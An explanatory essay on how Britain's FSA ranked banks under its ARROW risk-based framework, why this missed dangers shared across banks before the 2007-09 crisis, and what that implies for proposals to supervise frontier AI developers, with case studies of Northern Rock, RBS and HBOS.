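# How risk-based supervision failed before the financial crisis, and what that means for frontier AI

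## Banks, their supervisors and the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Under risk-based supervision, a regulator rations its attention by scoring each firm on the danger it poses, then watching the high scorers closely and leaving the low scorers mostly alone. Bank supervisors in Britain and several other countries worked this way in the years before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Britain's supervisor was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which an Act of 2000 had made the single regulator of the country's financial firms. Its scores, produced under a framework called ARROW, did little to reveal dangers that many banks shared. *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's own post-mortem, called what followed the greatest financial crisis for at least a century.

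People who study AI policy look back at this episode because new AI rules also sort what they regulate by assessed risk. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on the uses and models that its drafters judged more dangerous. Some proposals for going further borrow openly from banking. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, wants officials with bank-style powers to oversee the companies that build frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available), perhaps starting with those that use more than a set amount of computing power in training. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite banking supervision as a check that began by agreement among the supervised and became binding law only later. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls the present problem "structurally analogous" to the one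 in banking before 2008, because most safety work covers one model or one release at a time and few tools exist for spotting a danger that builds up across several laboratories. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out a limit to the comparison: financial markets, though complex, operate within fairly well-defined bounds, and AI systems are more opaque. Still, the method failed on banks even though they publish audited accounts, so it is worth understanding why before anyone relies on it for AI.

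### Capital, leverage and liquidity

Take an invented bank with £100 million of assets.

| What the bank owns | £m | Where the money came from | £m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 5 | Retail deposits | 45 |
| Mortgages | 95 | Wholesale funding | 50 |
| | | Capital | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits the bank has kept. It is a source of funds, and the bank has already lent it out along with everything else. Farag, Harland and Nixon therefore warn against talking of banks "holding" capital in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 primer from the Bank of England. The bank doesn't have to pay capital back, so capital can absorb losses. If £3 million of the mortgages go bad, the bank has £97 million of assets against £95 million of debts, and its capital shrinks to £2 million. If £6 million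 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

Banks expect some loans to fail and charge enough interest to cover the loss. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people, and expects five of them to pay nothing back, has to charge a little over 5 per cent interest to break even. Banks hold capital to absorb losses beyond those the interest was set to cover.

Leverage is the size of the bank's assets relative to its capital. This bank has assets of 20 times its capital, so a 5 per cent fall in their value wipes it out. At 50 times, a 2 per cent fall would do it. (Regulators usually turn the fraction over and speak of a leverage ratio, here 5 per cent, so that a low ratio means high leverage.)

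A bank also needs liquidity, which is the ability to pay out cash when it is due. Borrowers repay mortgages over decades, while many depositors can withdraw their money at any time. Much of a bank's purpose is to borrow short-term and lend long-term, and this works because people don't normally all want their money at once.

Suppose £20 million of the wholesale funding falls due this month, and the lenders decline to renew it because they have read bad news about mortgages elsewhere. None of the bank's own borrowers has missed a payment, and its assets still exceed its debts by £5 million. But it has only £5 million in cash and bonds, so it must raise another £15 million by selling mortgages in a hurry. If buyers offer 90p in the pound, it has to sell about £16.7 million of mortgages and loses £1.7 million. If buyers can tell that it is desperate and offer 75p, it has to sell £20 million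 and loses £5 million, which is all the capital it had. Brookings' *Bank Liquidity Requirements* says that a solvent bank can "die a sudden death" when its funders lose confidence. Once a panic is under way, a shortage of cash is hard to tell apart from insolvency, because the scramble for cash can itself cause the insolvency that people feared. Central banks exist partly to prevent this, by lending cash to solvent banks against assets that they can't sell quickly.

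### Wholesale funding and securitisation

Retail deposits come from households and ordinary firms. Wholesale funding is money that a bank borrows, much of it short-term, from professionals such as other banks and pension funds. Most depositors leave their accounts alone, partly because insurance covers their deposits. Farag and colleagues explain that wholesale lenders usually renew their loans in good times, but watch a bank's creditworthiness closely and may withdraw large sums under stress.

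In the decade to 2007, British banks used these markets to grow faster than their deposits. According to GlobalCapital's *Old Money*, the wholesale share of their funding rose from 28 to 48 per cent. At Northern Rock it rose from 40 to 77 per cent, the highest level among European banks, while the business grew by 23 per cent a year. By 2007 Northern Rock was the country's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009).

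Securitisation was another way to raise money. The invented bank could move £30 million of its mortgages into a separate company, which would sell bonds to investors and pay the investors from the borrowers' monthly instalments. The bank would then have £30 million in cash to lend again. The bonds usually come in slices. Holders of the bottom slice take the first losses, and the top slice gets the best credit rating because its holders lose money only after everyone below them has.

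The Financial Services Authority's review found that when the crisis broke, the vast majority of the losses sat with banks and bank-like firms that had high leverage. Many people in the industry had thought that selling loans to investors made banking safer, because a regional bank in the United States, for example, could pass the risk of its local economy to distant investors with diversified holdings. But trading desks at other banks had bought the bonds, and some banks had used derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) to take back part of the risk on loans they had sold. Even a bank that sold its loans outright had to carry them until the next sale, and if the market shut in the meantime it was stuck with them, as Northern Rock was.

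### The crisis

The crisis began with American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. New Century, the largest subprime lender, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and in July two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed, according to a timeline from the Council on Foreign Relations. On 9 August banks stopped lending to one another because none knew who held the bad loans.

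Northern Rock had no subprime loans, but it could no longer fund itself and turned to the Bank of England for support. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* recounts that the BBC broke the news at 8.30 pm on 13 September and that queues formed the next morning. Savers had reason to hurry, because British deposit insurance left even small depositors with part of the loss, and an ordinary insolvency would have frozen their accounts for months. Over a few days they withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. The Treasury announced a guarantee on 17 September, which ended the queues but not the withdrawals, and it nationalised the bank on 22 February 2008.

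In March 2008 JPMorgan Chase bought the failing Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The crisis got far worse in September. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Timeline on the Great Recession*, the US government took over the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the 7th, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed the largest bankruptcy in American history on the 15th, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG on the 16th. AIG had signed derivative contracts that required it to hand over more collateral if its credit rating fell. When the rating fell, these payments drained its cash and weakened its credit further.

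On 3 October President Bush signed a $700 billion rescue package, and the government then put capital directly into the largest banks. The British government bought large stakes in its own big banks the same month.

### Rules and supervision

Regulation, in the narrow sense, means rules written in advance for all banks of a given type. Supervision is continuing oversight of particular banks by officials with the power to get information and the discretion to act on it. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* compares supervisors to referees, who watch the game but don't play it. Unlike a referee, however, a supervisor can object to something that no rule forbids.

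Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains why banking needs supervision as well as rules. The public wants to limit the chance that a bank fails, but nobody can measure that chance directly, so the rules have to rely on proxies such as the amount of capital. A bank can meet these requirements and still be dangerous, whether by design or by accident. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the bank's loans are hard to value from its published accounts, so supervisors have to examine the bank from the inside.

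Examining banks is of limited use unless supervisors have the power to act on what they find. When Congress created national banks in the 1860s, federal examiners could tell an imprudent bank to change its practices. If the bank refused, they could act only if it had also broken the statute, and their only remedy was to close it, which was usually too drastic. In 1966 Congress added a milder remedy, an order to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, and it later added fines.

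Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, also points out that Congress never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. With a purpose that vague, critics can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on the supervisor. This is a reason for caution about the British Parliament's verdict on Northern Rock. The Treasury Committee called the bank's directors "the principal authors" of its troubles, but also said that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to keep the bank from posing a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the financial system as a whole. The charge against the FSA may well be right, but the run on the bank alone does not establish it.

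### Two uses of the word "risk"

Risk-based supervision and risk-weighted capital have different purposes, but they are easily confused because officials assess risk in both and the same agencies often run them.

Risk-weighted capital rules determine how much capital a bank must have for each asset. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from many countries, agrees the international version. Each class of asset gets a weight according to how risky the rule-makers think it is, and the bank's capital must be at least a set percentage of the weighted total. Suppose the invented bank's cash and bonds have a weight of zero and its mortgages a weight of 40 per cent (the weights are invented too). Its £95 million of mortgages then count as £38 million, and its £5 million of capital is 13 per cent of that. The main Basel minimum before the crisis was 8 per cent, so the bank passes easily.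 If it had business loans with a weight of 100 per cent instead of the mortgages, the same £5 million would be 5.3 per cent of the weighted total, and the bank would fail. Leverage is 20 times in both cases. Neither the risk-weighted ratio nor leverage shows whether the wholesale lenders will renew their loans next month.

Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk–Based Regulation*, describe the core of risk-based supervision as directing a regulator's resources at firms according to the risk they pose to the regulator's objectives. In May 2007, four months before the run, the Financial Services Authority (2007) showed a slide that defined a problem's priority as its impact if it occurs multiplied by the probability that it occurs. Supervisors score firms or issues, not classes of loan, and use a good deal of judgement in doing so. Wright, in *Risk Based Supervision*, a guidance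 note for the Toronto Centre, adds that the highest-impact firms are those whose failure could damage the wider economy.

Mistakes in the two systems also do different kinds of damage. Officials who score one bank's risk too low leave that bank unwatched, but if rule-makers set a weight too low, every bank that holds the asset can run on thin capital, including those that supervisors visit every week. The second kind of mistake was widespread before 2007. From about 2003, leverage rose sharply at many large banks while the risk-adjusted measures stayed flat. Much of the growth was in trading books, the securities and derivatives that banks held to buy and sell, for which capital requirements were extremely low. One bank in the Financial Services Authority's review had 57 per cent of its assets in trading in 2007, and the rules required it to hold market-risk capital worth 0.1 per cent of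 those assets.

A supervisor could have given that bank the highest score and still found it in full compliance. This doesn't excuse supervisors, because good ones are supposed to object even when a bank complies with the rules. But the scoring deserves only part of the blame for the crisis, and perhaps the smaller part. Tarullo reports a fair degree of consensus that inadequate and outdated rules were the main regulatory cause, alongside massive failures of risk management at the banks.

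## How supervisors ranked banks by risk

ARROW stood for Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating Framework, according to Manzoor's *Hitting the target*, a guide for compliance staff. The FSA began to roll it out in 2003 and introduced a revised version, ARROW II, in 2006. In both versions, "risk" meant the risk that the FSA would miss one of the four objectives Parliament had set it: maintaining confidence in the financial system, helping the public to understand it, protecting consumers and reducing financial crime. These risks could differ from the ones that worried a firm's own managers. For example, a firm that profited from selling people unsuitable investments could be in no danger itself and still score badly.

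To score a firm, the FSA used its usual formula of impact multiplied by probability, as Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework* reports.

### Scoring a firm

The FSA assessed impact first, mainly from figures in the regulatory returns that firms already had to submit. *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services* (Black, 2004) lists the measures in the first version: total assets and deposits for a bank, the value and volume of daily trades for a securities firm, and annual turnover for a firm that sold financial products. The FSA then sorted firms into four bands from low to high, with more than 80 per cent in the low band and about 1 per cent in the high band.

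The FSA did no further scoring of firms in the low band. It sampled their returns and directed their questions to a call centre. It visited them only as part of a project on an industry-wide theme, such as the sale of a suspect investment product, and made no random visits.

For all other firms, supervisors then judged probability. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the Financial Services Authority's report on a bank that the government rescued in 2008, describes how they did this. Supervisors began with the risks inherent in the firm's products and lines of business. They then considered how well the firm's controls, management and culture contained those risks, and whether it had enough capital and liquidity to absorb what was left. This gave them a "net" probability.

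The first version was a fairly cautious system on paper. Supervisors marked 45 separate elements against seven kinds of harm. Software then gave each group its worst mark, rather than an average that could hide a bad one. If a supervisor entered "don't know", the group defaulted to medium high. Supervisors could override the software if they gave reasons, and a panel of senior managers then challenged the scores.

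### What the score decided

The scores, and impact above all, determined how the FSA dealt with each firm. The FSA sent the board of each individually assessed firm a letter setting out the risks, along with a "risk mitigation programme", a list of things to put right. The firm's own managers were responsible for most of the actions, and supervisors often just asked them to confirm that they had done the work. Firms had to keep the letter confidential. The FSA also set the time until the next full review, which for the Royal Bank of Scotland was two years, with a desk-based check in between. From 2006, a firm that the FSA thought well run could also earn a "regulatory dividend" of lighter treatment.

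The firms with the highest impact had "close and continuous" supervision, which meant a planned schedule of meetings with senior managers rather than officials stationed at the firm. At these meetings, supervisors checked progress on the risks they had already listed and tried to spot new ones.

A central department received banks' returns, including the figures on capital and liquidity, and alerted supervisors to breaches and other warning signs. Supervisors did not routinely review the returns themselves. This saved them a great deal of time, but it also meant that a bank could grow steadily weaker without breaching any limits, and its supervisors might not hear much about it. The Financial Services Authority later concluded that the arrangement had left supervisors with too little day-to-day contact with the most important figures.

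### Three invented banks

Suppose a regulator has 15 supervisors and three banks, each big enough to need an individual assessment. The numbers are illustrative. ARROW used bands and judgement where this table has percentages, and the FSA did not allocate staff so strictly by score.

| | Large bank | Mid-sized bank | Small bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets (£bn) | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Impact (one point per £2bn) | 100 | 20 | 2 |
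| Chance of failure from the business itself | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Reduction for controls and governance | 4 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| Reduction for capital and liquidity | 2 points | 4 points | 5 points |
| Net probability | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| **Risk (impact × net probability)** | **4.0** | **1.6** | **0.4** |
| **Supervisors** | **10** | **4** | **1** |

The small bank is five times as likely to fail as the large one but gets a tenth as many supervisory staff. This allocation is sensible because the large bank's failure would do fifty times the harm.

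The table would look the same if all three banks owned the same kind of mortgage bond and borrowed from the same few wholesale lenders. A good supervisor would notice that the large bank relied on short-term borrowing, and might mark it down on liquidity. But the formula has no input for what the other two banks hold or who funds them.

The chance that all three banks fail together depends heavily on whether their troubles are related. If they are unrelated, that chance is 4 per cent of 8 per cent of 20 per cent, or about 1 in 1,600. But if there is a 4 per cent chance that wholesale lenders become worried about mortgages and stop lending to all three, causing them all to fail, the chance of a triple failure is at least 1 in 25. The net probabilities can be the same in both cases, because in the second this one event accounts for all of the large bank's 4 per cent, while the other banks have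 further problems of their own. The scores add up to 6.0 either way, so the total does not reflect the extra harm done when three banks fail at once rather than years apart. A regulator can often sell one failed bank to a healthy rival, but if three fail at once there may be no healthy rival left.

ARROW's designers knew that scoring firms one by one could miss patterns across them. In the 1990s, earlier regulators had been slow to see that many firms were selling people unsuitable pensions, partly because nobody combined the data from individual firms. So the FSA had a separate division assess the economy and industry trends, and published a yearly outlook that supervisors were supposed to use when they scored a firm. Black warned in 2004 that supervisors might simply append the outlook to the file. The FSA also had teams for whole sectors, including banking, but it later said that these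 teams and the supervisors did not share information effectively. ARROW therefore allowed for dangers shared across firms, but outside its scoring formula, and it relied on people to pass information on.

### The case for ranking

In 2007 the FSA had around 2,800 staff and regulated nearly 30,000 firms, according to *The Financial Services Authority* (2007), a review by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Even if every employee had been a supervisor, each would have had ten or eleven firms to watch. More than 14,000 firms had come under the FSA's regulation in a single year, when it took over mortgage business and insurance sales. The FSA said in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, that after this expansion over 90 per cent of its firms had no dedicated supervisor.

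A regulator in that position will neglect most firms most of the time, whatever it calls its method. Black and Baldwin point out that regulators have always had to choose which rules to enforce and against whom, and that a risk-based framework makes the choice explicit. Before ARROW, the FSA's predecessors chose largely by habit, visiting a small building society every six months and a large insurer every three years. One senior official told Black that once there was a single measure, staff realised they had been "fiddling around with a small bank" while a large insurance company was in much worse shape.

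Simple arithmetic also supports spending more time on large banks. Suppose an extra week of supervision cuts any bank's chance of failure by a tenth. That removes 0.4 points of risk at the large bank in the table and 0.04 at the small one, so a supervisor who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should spend the week at the large bank. Anyone who disagrees has to argue either that the scores are wrong or that harm doesn't add up in this way. Both objections have some merit, but neither justifies going back to visiting building societies twice a year.

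A regulator that publishes its priorities can defend them. The FSA said openly that it ran a "non-zero failure" regime, meaning that some firms would fail and it would not try to save them all. An official told Black that having a system protected everyone from the costly and unworkable rules that politicians tend to demand after a scandal.

It is harder to say whether the FSA's effort followed its scores. The National Audit Office found that the FSA could not tell from its time records what it spent on supervising any particular firm, and told it to start checking spending against risk. Some staff did move. According to one estimate that Black reports, the number of staff supervising banks fell by 30 to 40 per cent, with a matching rise in insurance. Some people inside the FSA thought the shift would have happened anyway, because falling share prices had exposed how weak the insurers were.

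### From Barings to the "limited touch"

The idea was older than the FSA. The Bank of England, which used to supervise banks, began work on a ranking system after the merchant bank Barings collapsed in the mid-1990s. Officials whom Black interviewed thought the Bank had been right to let Barings go under. But the Bank couldn't say how risky it had thought Barings was, or explain how it had supervised Barings in the years before, and one of the officials said that "bureaucracies need tidy processes".

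The FSA inherited this work along with the Bank's supervisors. It also inherited staff from several other regulators, each with its own methods, and wanted one system for all of them. It set out its plans in January 2000 in a policy paper, *A new regulator for the new millennium*. Financial Regulation International's *FSA Progress Report Paints a More Detailed Picture of Risk-Related Supervision* summarises the central idea, which was that the FSA would not try to prevent every business failure or investor loss and would match its limited resources to its objectives. Accountancy Age's *FSA proposes new risk-based strategy* reported that the FSA would concentrate on companies with 64 per cent of the market, and that 80 per cent of its firms would have little effect on its objectives if they ran into trouble.

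Five years later the government took up the idea for regulators of every kind. Sir Philip Hampton's review of inspection and enforcement, published in March 2005, covered 62 national regulators and more than 400 local authorities, according to *Risk&Regulation* (2005), a magazine from the ESRC Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation at the London School of Economics. Hampton cited the FSA's framework as one of four good examples and recommended that all regulators adopt a risk-based approach to enforcement, which later became a statutory duty.

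Ministers were keen on the goal in Hampton's title, *Reducing administrative burdens*. When the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, launched the government's action plan in May 2005, he promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch", with no inspection, form-filling or information requirement without justification. Two days later the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, gave a speech suggesting that the FSA was getting in the way of business. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that the FSA had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, while American regulators used far more on banks of similar size. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object.

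Ranking firms by risk is a different policy from supervising them lightly, although British politicians often spoke of the two together. The formula in the worked example allocates 15 supervisors but doesn't determine whether 15 is enough, and a regulator could use the same table to allocate 150. Australia's regulator adopted a similar scoring system after the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, and used it to become tougher. Black reports that its direct contact with firms rose by over 20 per cent, and that its enforcement actions almost doubled between 2001 and 2003.

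It is uncertain how much political pressure restrained the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA wrote in 2011 that if its leaders had proposed tougher supervision of banks before the crisis, they would almost certainly have faced complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness. This is plausible, but the FSA had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. In the same report, it also held its senior managers responsible for the design of its supervision, and found that they had shared the common belief that financial innovation had made the system more stable.

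Outsiders mostly admired the results. France and Colombia adopted versions of the FSA's model. In April 2007, less than five months before the run on Northern Rock, the National Audit Office reported that the FSA was highly regarded at home and abroad, and that other regulators increasingly saw its risk-based approach as a model to follow. Ed Balls, the minister responsible for the City, called the FSA "a world leader in a number of areas". The Treasury had asked the auditors about five topics: performance management, work with other regulators, international influence, financial crime and consumers' understanding of finance. They found that the FSA had a consistent way of matching resources to risk, but nobody had asked them to assess whether the banks were sound.

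### Choices behind the scores

By then Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, had spent several years studying how regulators built these systems. In *The emergence of risk-based regulation and the new public management* (2005), she used ARROW to examine the choices a regulator makes in turning its objectives into a working system, and the paradoxes that follow. Her more detailed 2004 study draws on interviews with senior regulators in Britain, Canada and Australia, so it is better evidence of how they designed the systems than of how well the systems worked.

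The FSA had to choose where to draw the lines between impact bands, which determined how large a failure it was prepared to risk. Black calls this an art, not a science. Officials drew the lines partly by checking whether firms ended up in the bands where officials felt they belonged. The FSA also gave credit unions a higher impact score than their size merited, to justify the considerable time it had already decided to spend helping them adjust to regulation.

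Supervisors also chose to measure a firm's impact by its size. The insurer HIH turned out to have covered over half of Australia's builders, who had to stop work when it collapsed. Supervisors could not have seen this dependence from HIH's balance sheet. Black used this example to argue that "macro-prudential" effects, meaning effects on the whole system, are notoriously hard to capture in an impact score.

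Supervisors also differed in how they combined marks and whether they scored impact, and the final rating alone did not reveal these differences. Black imagined a firm marked low, medium, medium, high and low. Australia's system would have rated it medium overall, Britain's would have rated it high, and Canada's would have left the rating to the supervisor. The Canadians also refused to score impact, because they thought customers of a small firm deserved as much protection as customers of a large one.

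Black worried most about the people doing the scoring. Managers had told staff that ARROW would protect them from criticism if they followed its rules. That made it safest for an official to do nothing about a danger the rules didn't cover, a problem Black called "process-induced myopia". The FSA kept a watchlist for problems the scoring had missed, and senior managers reviewed it at least once a month. But it was a list of firms, so a danger spread thinly across many of them had no obvious place on it.

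## What the rankings said about the banks that failed

In the summer of 2007, ARROW's scores gave the FSA little cause for alarm about any of Britain's big banks. Supervisors had put Northern Rock on the FSA's longest review cycle and rated the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) a middling risk. The government had nationalised Northern Rock by the following February, and it eventually put £45.5 billion into RBS to stop the bank collapsing.

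The FSA's auditors blamed the failure of Northern Rock mainly on supervisors not following the method. In its review of RBS, the FSA's board found that supervisors had mostly followed the method, and blamed the method itself. RBS is therefore the better test of risk scoring, though the Northern Rock audit also found one or two flaws in the design.

### Northern Rock

Hector Sants, who had become the FSA's chief executive in July 2007, ordered an internal audit that October, a month after the run. The auditors examined the FSA's work on the bank from January 2005 to 9 August 2007. The FSA published a summary in March 2008, which listed four failings:

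- Supervisors did not press the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed.
- Their own managers did not properly check the quality and rigour of their work.
- Too few people supervised the bank directly.
- The FSA did not make sure that supervisors used all the information it had about the bank's risks.

The FSA correctly classed Northern Rock as a high-impact firm, which should have meant regular "close and continuous" meetings with its senior managers. But Moore reported in The Independent (*The blame game*, 2008) that supervisors held no such meetings in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part of 2007.

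The FSA made its most important decision about the bank in February 2006, when an internal panel considered the latest risk assessment and lengthened the gap between full reviews from two years to three. After the assessment, the bank was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, one of the few issues the FSA did flag was the finance director's upcoming retirement.

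The auditors could not establish whether the analysis behind this decision was sound, because the FSA had kept no formal records of the key meetings, contrary to its standard practice. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers supervised the bank. The bank then moved to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group, and was not grouped with other banks until February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it, and none met its senior managers during the audit period. The division was also busy with several large takeovers and with Basel II, a new version of the international capital rules.

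Much of this is ordinary bad management, which could happen under any method of supervision. But the information supervisors gave the panel in February 2006 met the FSA's requirements, which didn't include any serious financial analysis. A team could follow the rules without showing the panel how a bank's funding compared with its rivals'. The auditors thought such a comparison might have drawn attention to Northern Rock's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and reliance on wholesale markets.

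They also found that nothing prompted supervisors to reconsider, between reviews, how closely to watch the bank. At Northern Rock's growth rate of 23 per cent a year, a bank grows by 86 per cent in three years, so by the next review the panel's judgement would have been based on the bank when it was little more than half as big.

Rosemary Hilary, the FSA's director of internal audit, nevertheless said that the review supported the risk-based approach and that the problem was mainly how the FSA had applied it. Executives from several leading British banks disagreed. Two days after the review was published, they told American diplomats that the system itself had failed, because it had not moved Northern Rock up the risk scale as its mortgage lending expanded. *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008), a diplomatic cable from US Embassy London, also records their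 suspicion that Sants, who was new to the job, was using the audit to make a fresh start. The bankers' complaint about the system fits the auditors' findings fairly well.

It is less clear that the FSA lacked the information it needed. When the Treasury Committee questioned the FSA's leaders, the MP Michael Fallon asked why nobody had acted if the FSA had known for two years that Northern Rock's funding made its business model "extreme". According to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*, Sants replied that the combination of events was unprecedented and that nobody could have foreseen it. That is a reasonable defence of a low probability score, but a weaker one of a three-year gap between reviews, since supervisors visit banks partly to find things they haven't foreseen.

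### The Royal Bank of Scotland

RBS was a far larger bank, with 226,400 employees and offices in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) gave it the top impact score throughout the period the FSA's board later reviewed, from 2005 to the bank's failure in October 2008. Its probability score started at "medium low", then rose to "medium high minus" and stayed there until February 2008, five months after the run on Northern Rock. The FSA did not score any of the largest British banks as "high" until May 2008, two months after Bear Stearns collapsed.

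The formal scores lagged behind what supervisors thought, so they understate how worried the FSA was about RBS in the winter of 2007–08. Supervisors put the bank on the watchlist in November 2007 and added its capital to the list of concerns in December. By March 2008 senior FSA officials were pressing it to raise money from shareholders. But the reviewers found no sign that anyone at the FSA saw RBS as an especially risky bank before the autumn of 2007.

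The scores were unremarkable partly because panels compared each bank with its peers, and RBS seemed much like the others. Such comparisons can identify a bank that is worse than the rest, but they can't show that all of them are in danger. Here they also failed to identify RBS as the worst, although it had less capital than its peers and relied more on overnight borrowing. The FSA's reviewers thought that better information from the team covering the whole banking sector might have exposed the capital gap earlier.

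#### Commercial property and ABN AMRO

Supervisors did identify one of the dangers that later hurt RBS most. Their 2005 assessment listed the size, concentration and growth of its commercial property lending as a key risk. They considered capping its commercial lending but decided, in line with the FSA's thinking at the time, that growth targets were a matter for the bank's board. Instead, they asked RBS to develop better stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn.

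RBS made little apparent progress with the tests, and supervisors did not go back to the idea of a cap. The bank's chief executive had seen the 2005 letter in draft and asked for changes, one of which may have weakened the warning about corporate lending. By 2007 the number of issues on RBS's risk mitigation programme had fallen from 42 to 16, and supervisors had rewarded the bank with a regulatory dividend. Between 2007 and 2010 RBS lost £32.5 billion on its loans, particularly in commercial property. It lost £17.7 billion on credit trading, which includes the mortgage-linked securities that people usually associate with the crisis.

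In 2007 RBS led a group of banks that bought ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. RBS could get very little private information about ABN AMRO, which the FSA's chairman later described as "two lever arch folders and a CD". It paid mostly with borrowed money, much of it short-term. The FSA had no formal power to approve or refuse the deal, and spent a good deal of effort on who would be the lead regulator if Barclays, a rival bidder, won. Meanwhile supervisors continued their scheduled ARROW review of RBS. Their letter, sent on 25 October 2007, just after the purchase went through, expressly left out the risks of the deal. They planned to assess those in the second half of 2008, but RBS ran out of funding in October 2008, before they had done so.

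#### Staff and attention

In August 2007 about six people supervised RBS, half of a team of 12 that also covered Barclays. By October the number had fallen to four and a half, because the FSA needed staff to deal with the crisis elsewhere. One person covered investment banking at both banks until leaving in September. A colleague then did the work alongside other duties until the FSA found a replacement the following April. In 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS.

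The reviewers noted that RBS's investment bank received attention broadly in proportion to its impact score, compared with other parts of the group. In this respect ARROW worked as intended, dividing the available staff by risk, but there were far too few staff.

The FSA assigned few staff to the soundness of banks, and its leaders also paid the subject little attention. It accounted for one of the 61 major topics that the board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007, one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports, and five of the 229 items from the director responsible for the big retail banks. Two of those five were about how the British and Dutch regulators would divide their duties in connection with the bids for ABN AMRO. In November 2005 the board's risk committee discussed six key risks in detail, including natural disasters and the effect of terrorism or avian flu on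 markets. Board members told the reviewers that they had also talked informally about risks to the banking system and had thought them manageable.

The reviewers questioned several of the supervisors' judgements, especially about ABN AMRO. But they found only one clear departure from the FSA's procedures: the team had not established the bank's exact capital position at the end of March 2008. Otherwise the team had largely done what the FSA expected.

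### HBOS and the two kinds of failure

HBOS, which owned Halifax and Bank of Scotland, asked for emergency funding on 1 October 2008, according to the Bank of England's *Publication of the PRA and FCA review into the failure of HBOS* (2015). The official account is *The failure of HBOS plc*, by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA. They held the bank's board ultimately responsible, but found that the FSA had not appreciated the full extent of the risks and had put too few resources into supervising large banks. As a result, according to Financial Reporter's *HBOS report*, supervisors reacted too late, paid too little attention to the business model and trusted the bank's managers too much. The consequences at RBS were very similar.

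Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, told MPs that the problem at HBOS and RBS was entirely different from the one at Northern Rock. He described the supervision of HBOS as "a competent execution" of a mistaken philosophy, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). The records of Northern Rock and RBS show that supervisors did treat the two banks very differently.

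| | Northern Rock | RBS |
|---|---|---|
| Close and continuous meetings, 2005 and 2006 | 1 | 50 |
| Time set until next full review | 3 years | 2 years |
| Risk mitigation programme | None after the 2006 review | 42 issues in 2005, 16 in 2007 |
| Heads of department in charge | 3 | 2 |
| Reviewers' main criticism | Supervisors did not follow the method | The method was flawed |

Northern Rock would probably still have failed if the FSA had supervised it as diligently as it supervised RBS. The FSA would have held dozens more meetings with the bank, kept better minutes and sent it a list of improvements to make. But supervisors had no duty to question a bank's overall strategy, and Northern Rock failed because of its strategy.

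Both reviews came from the FSA, whose leaders had something to gain from each verdict. In March 2008 they were still defending their approach to regulation, so it suited them to treat Northern Rock as an exception. By 2011 the government had decided to break up the FSA, and its chairman had less reason to defend the old approach because he had arrived too late to have designed it. These motives don't make either verdict wrong, and the recorded meeting counts and scores support the distinction the FSA drew.

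### Would another method have done better?

When the FSA published the Northern Rock audit, its board said it was "by no means the case" that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome. One of its non-executive directors later told Turner that the FSA had made "a complete hash" of Northern Rock, but that perfect work within the same regulatory structure would have made almost no difference to the crisis.

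This defends the supervisors better than it defends the method. If ARROW could not have saved Northern Rock even when applied carefully, it offered less protection than its supporters thought. Perhaps no other method would have done better. The FSA found that a bank already short of funding can do very little to improve its position, so supervisors would have had to intervene years earlier, when the bank was growing fast and making money.

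Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, doubted that they could have. He told the committee that banks would have pointed to a decade of profits and asked for proof that their risks would end badly, which no regulator could have given. The MPs were unimpressed and replied that the FSA was an independent body and "did not need permission from politicians" to do its job. Both points seem right to me, but King's better explains why a higher score might have changed little.

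#### Four countries

In *The Turner Review*, the Financial Services Authority compared its supervision with that of the United States, Spain and Canada. American and Spanish supervisors worked far more intensively than the FSA. One American agency kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, and two other agencies had staff there too. Examiners checked procedures down to individual loan files. Even after the expansion that the FSA began in 2008, a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors, none of them permanently on site. Canada's approach was closer to Britain's, with few supervisors per bank and less checking of individual loans.

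| | Hit hard by the crisis | Less affected by March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive inspection** | United States | Spain |
| **Fewer supervisors, less file-checking** | Britain | Canada |

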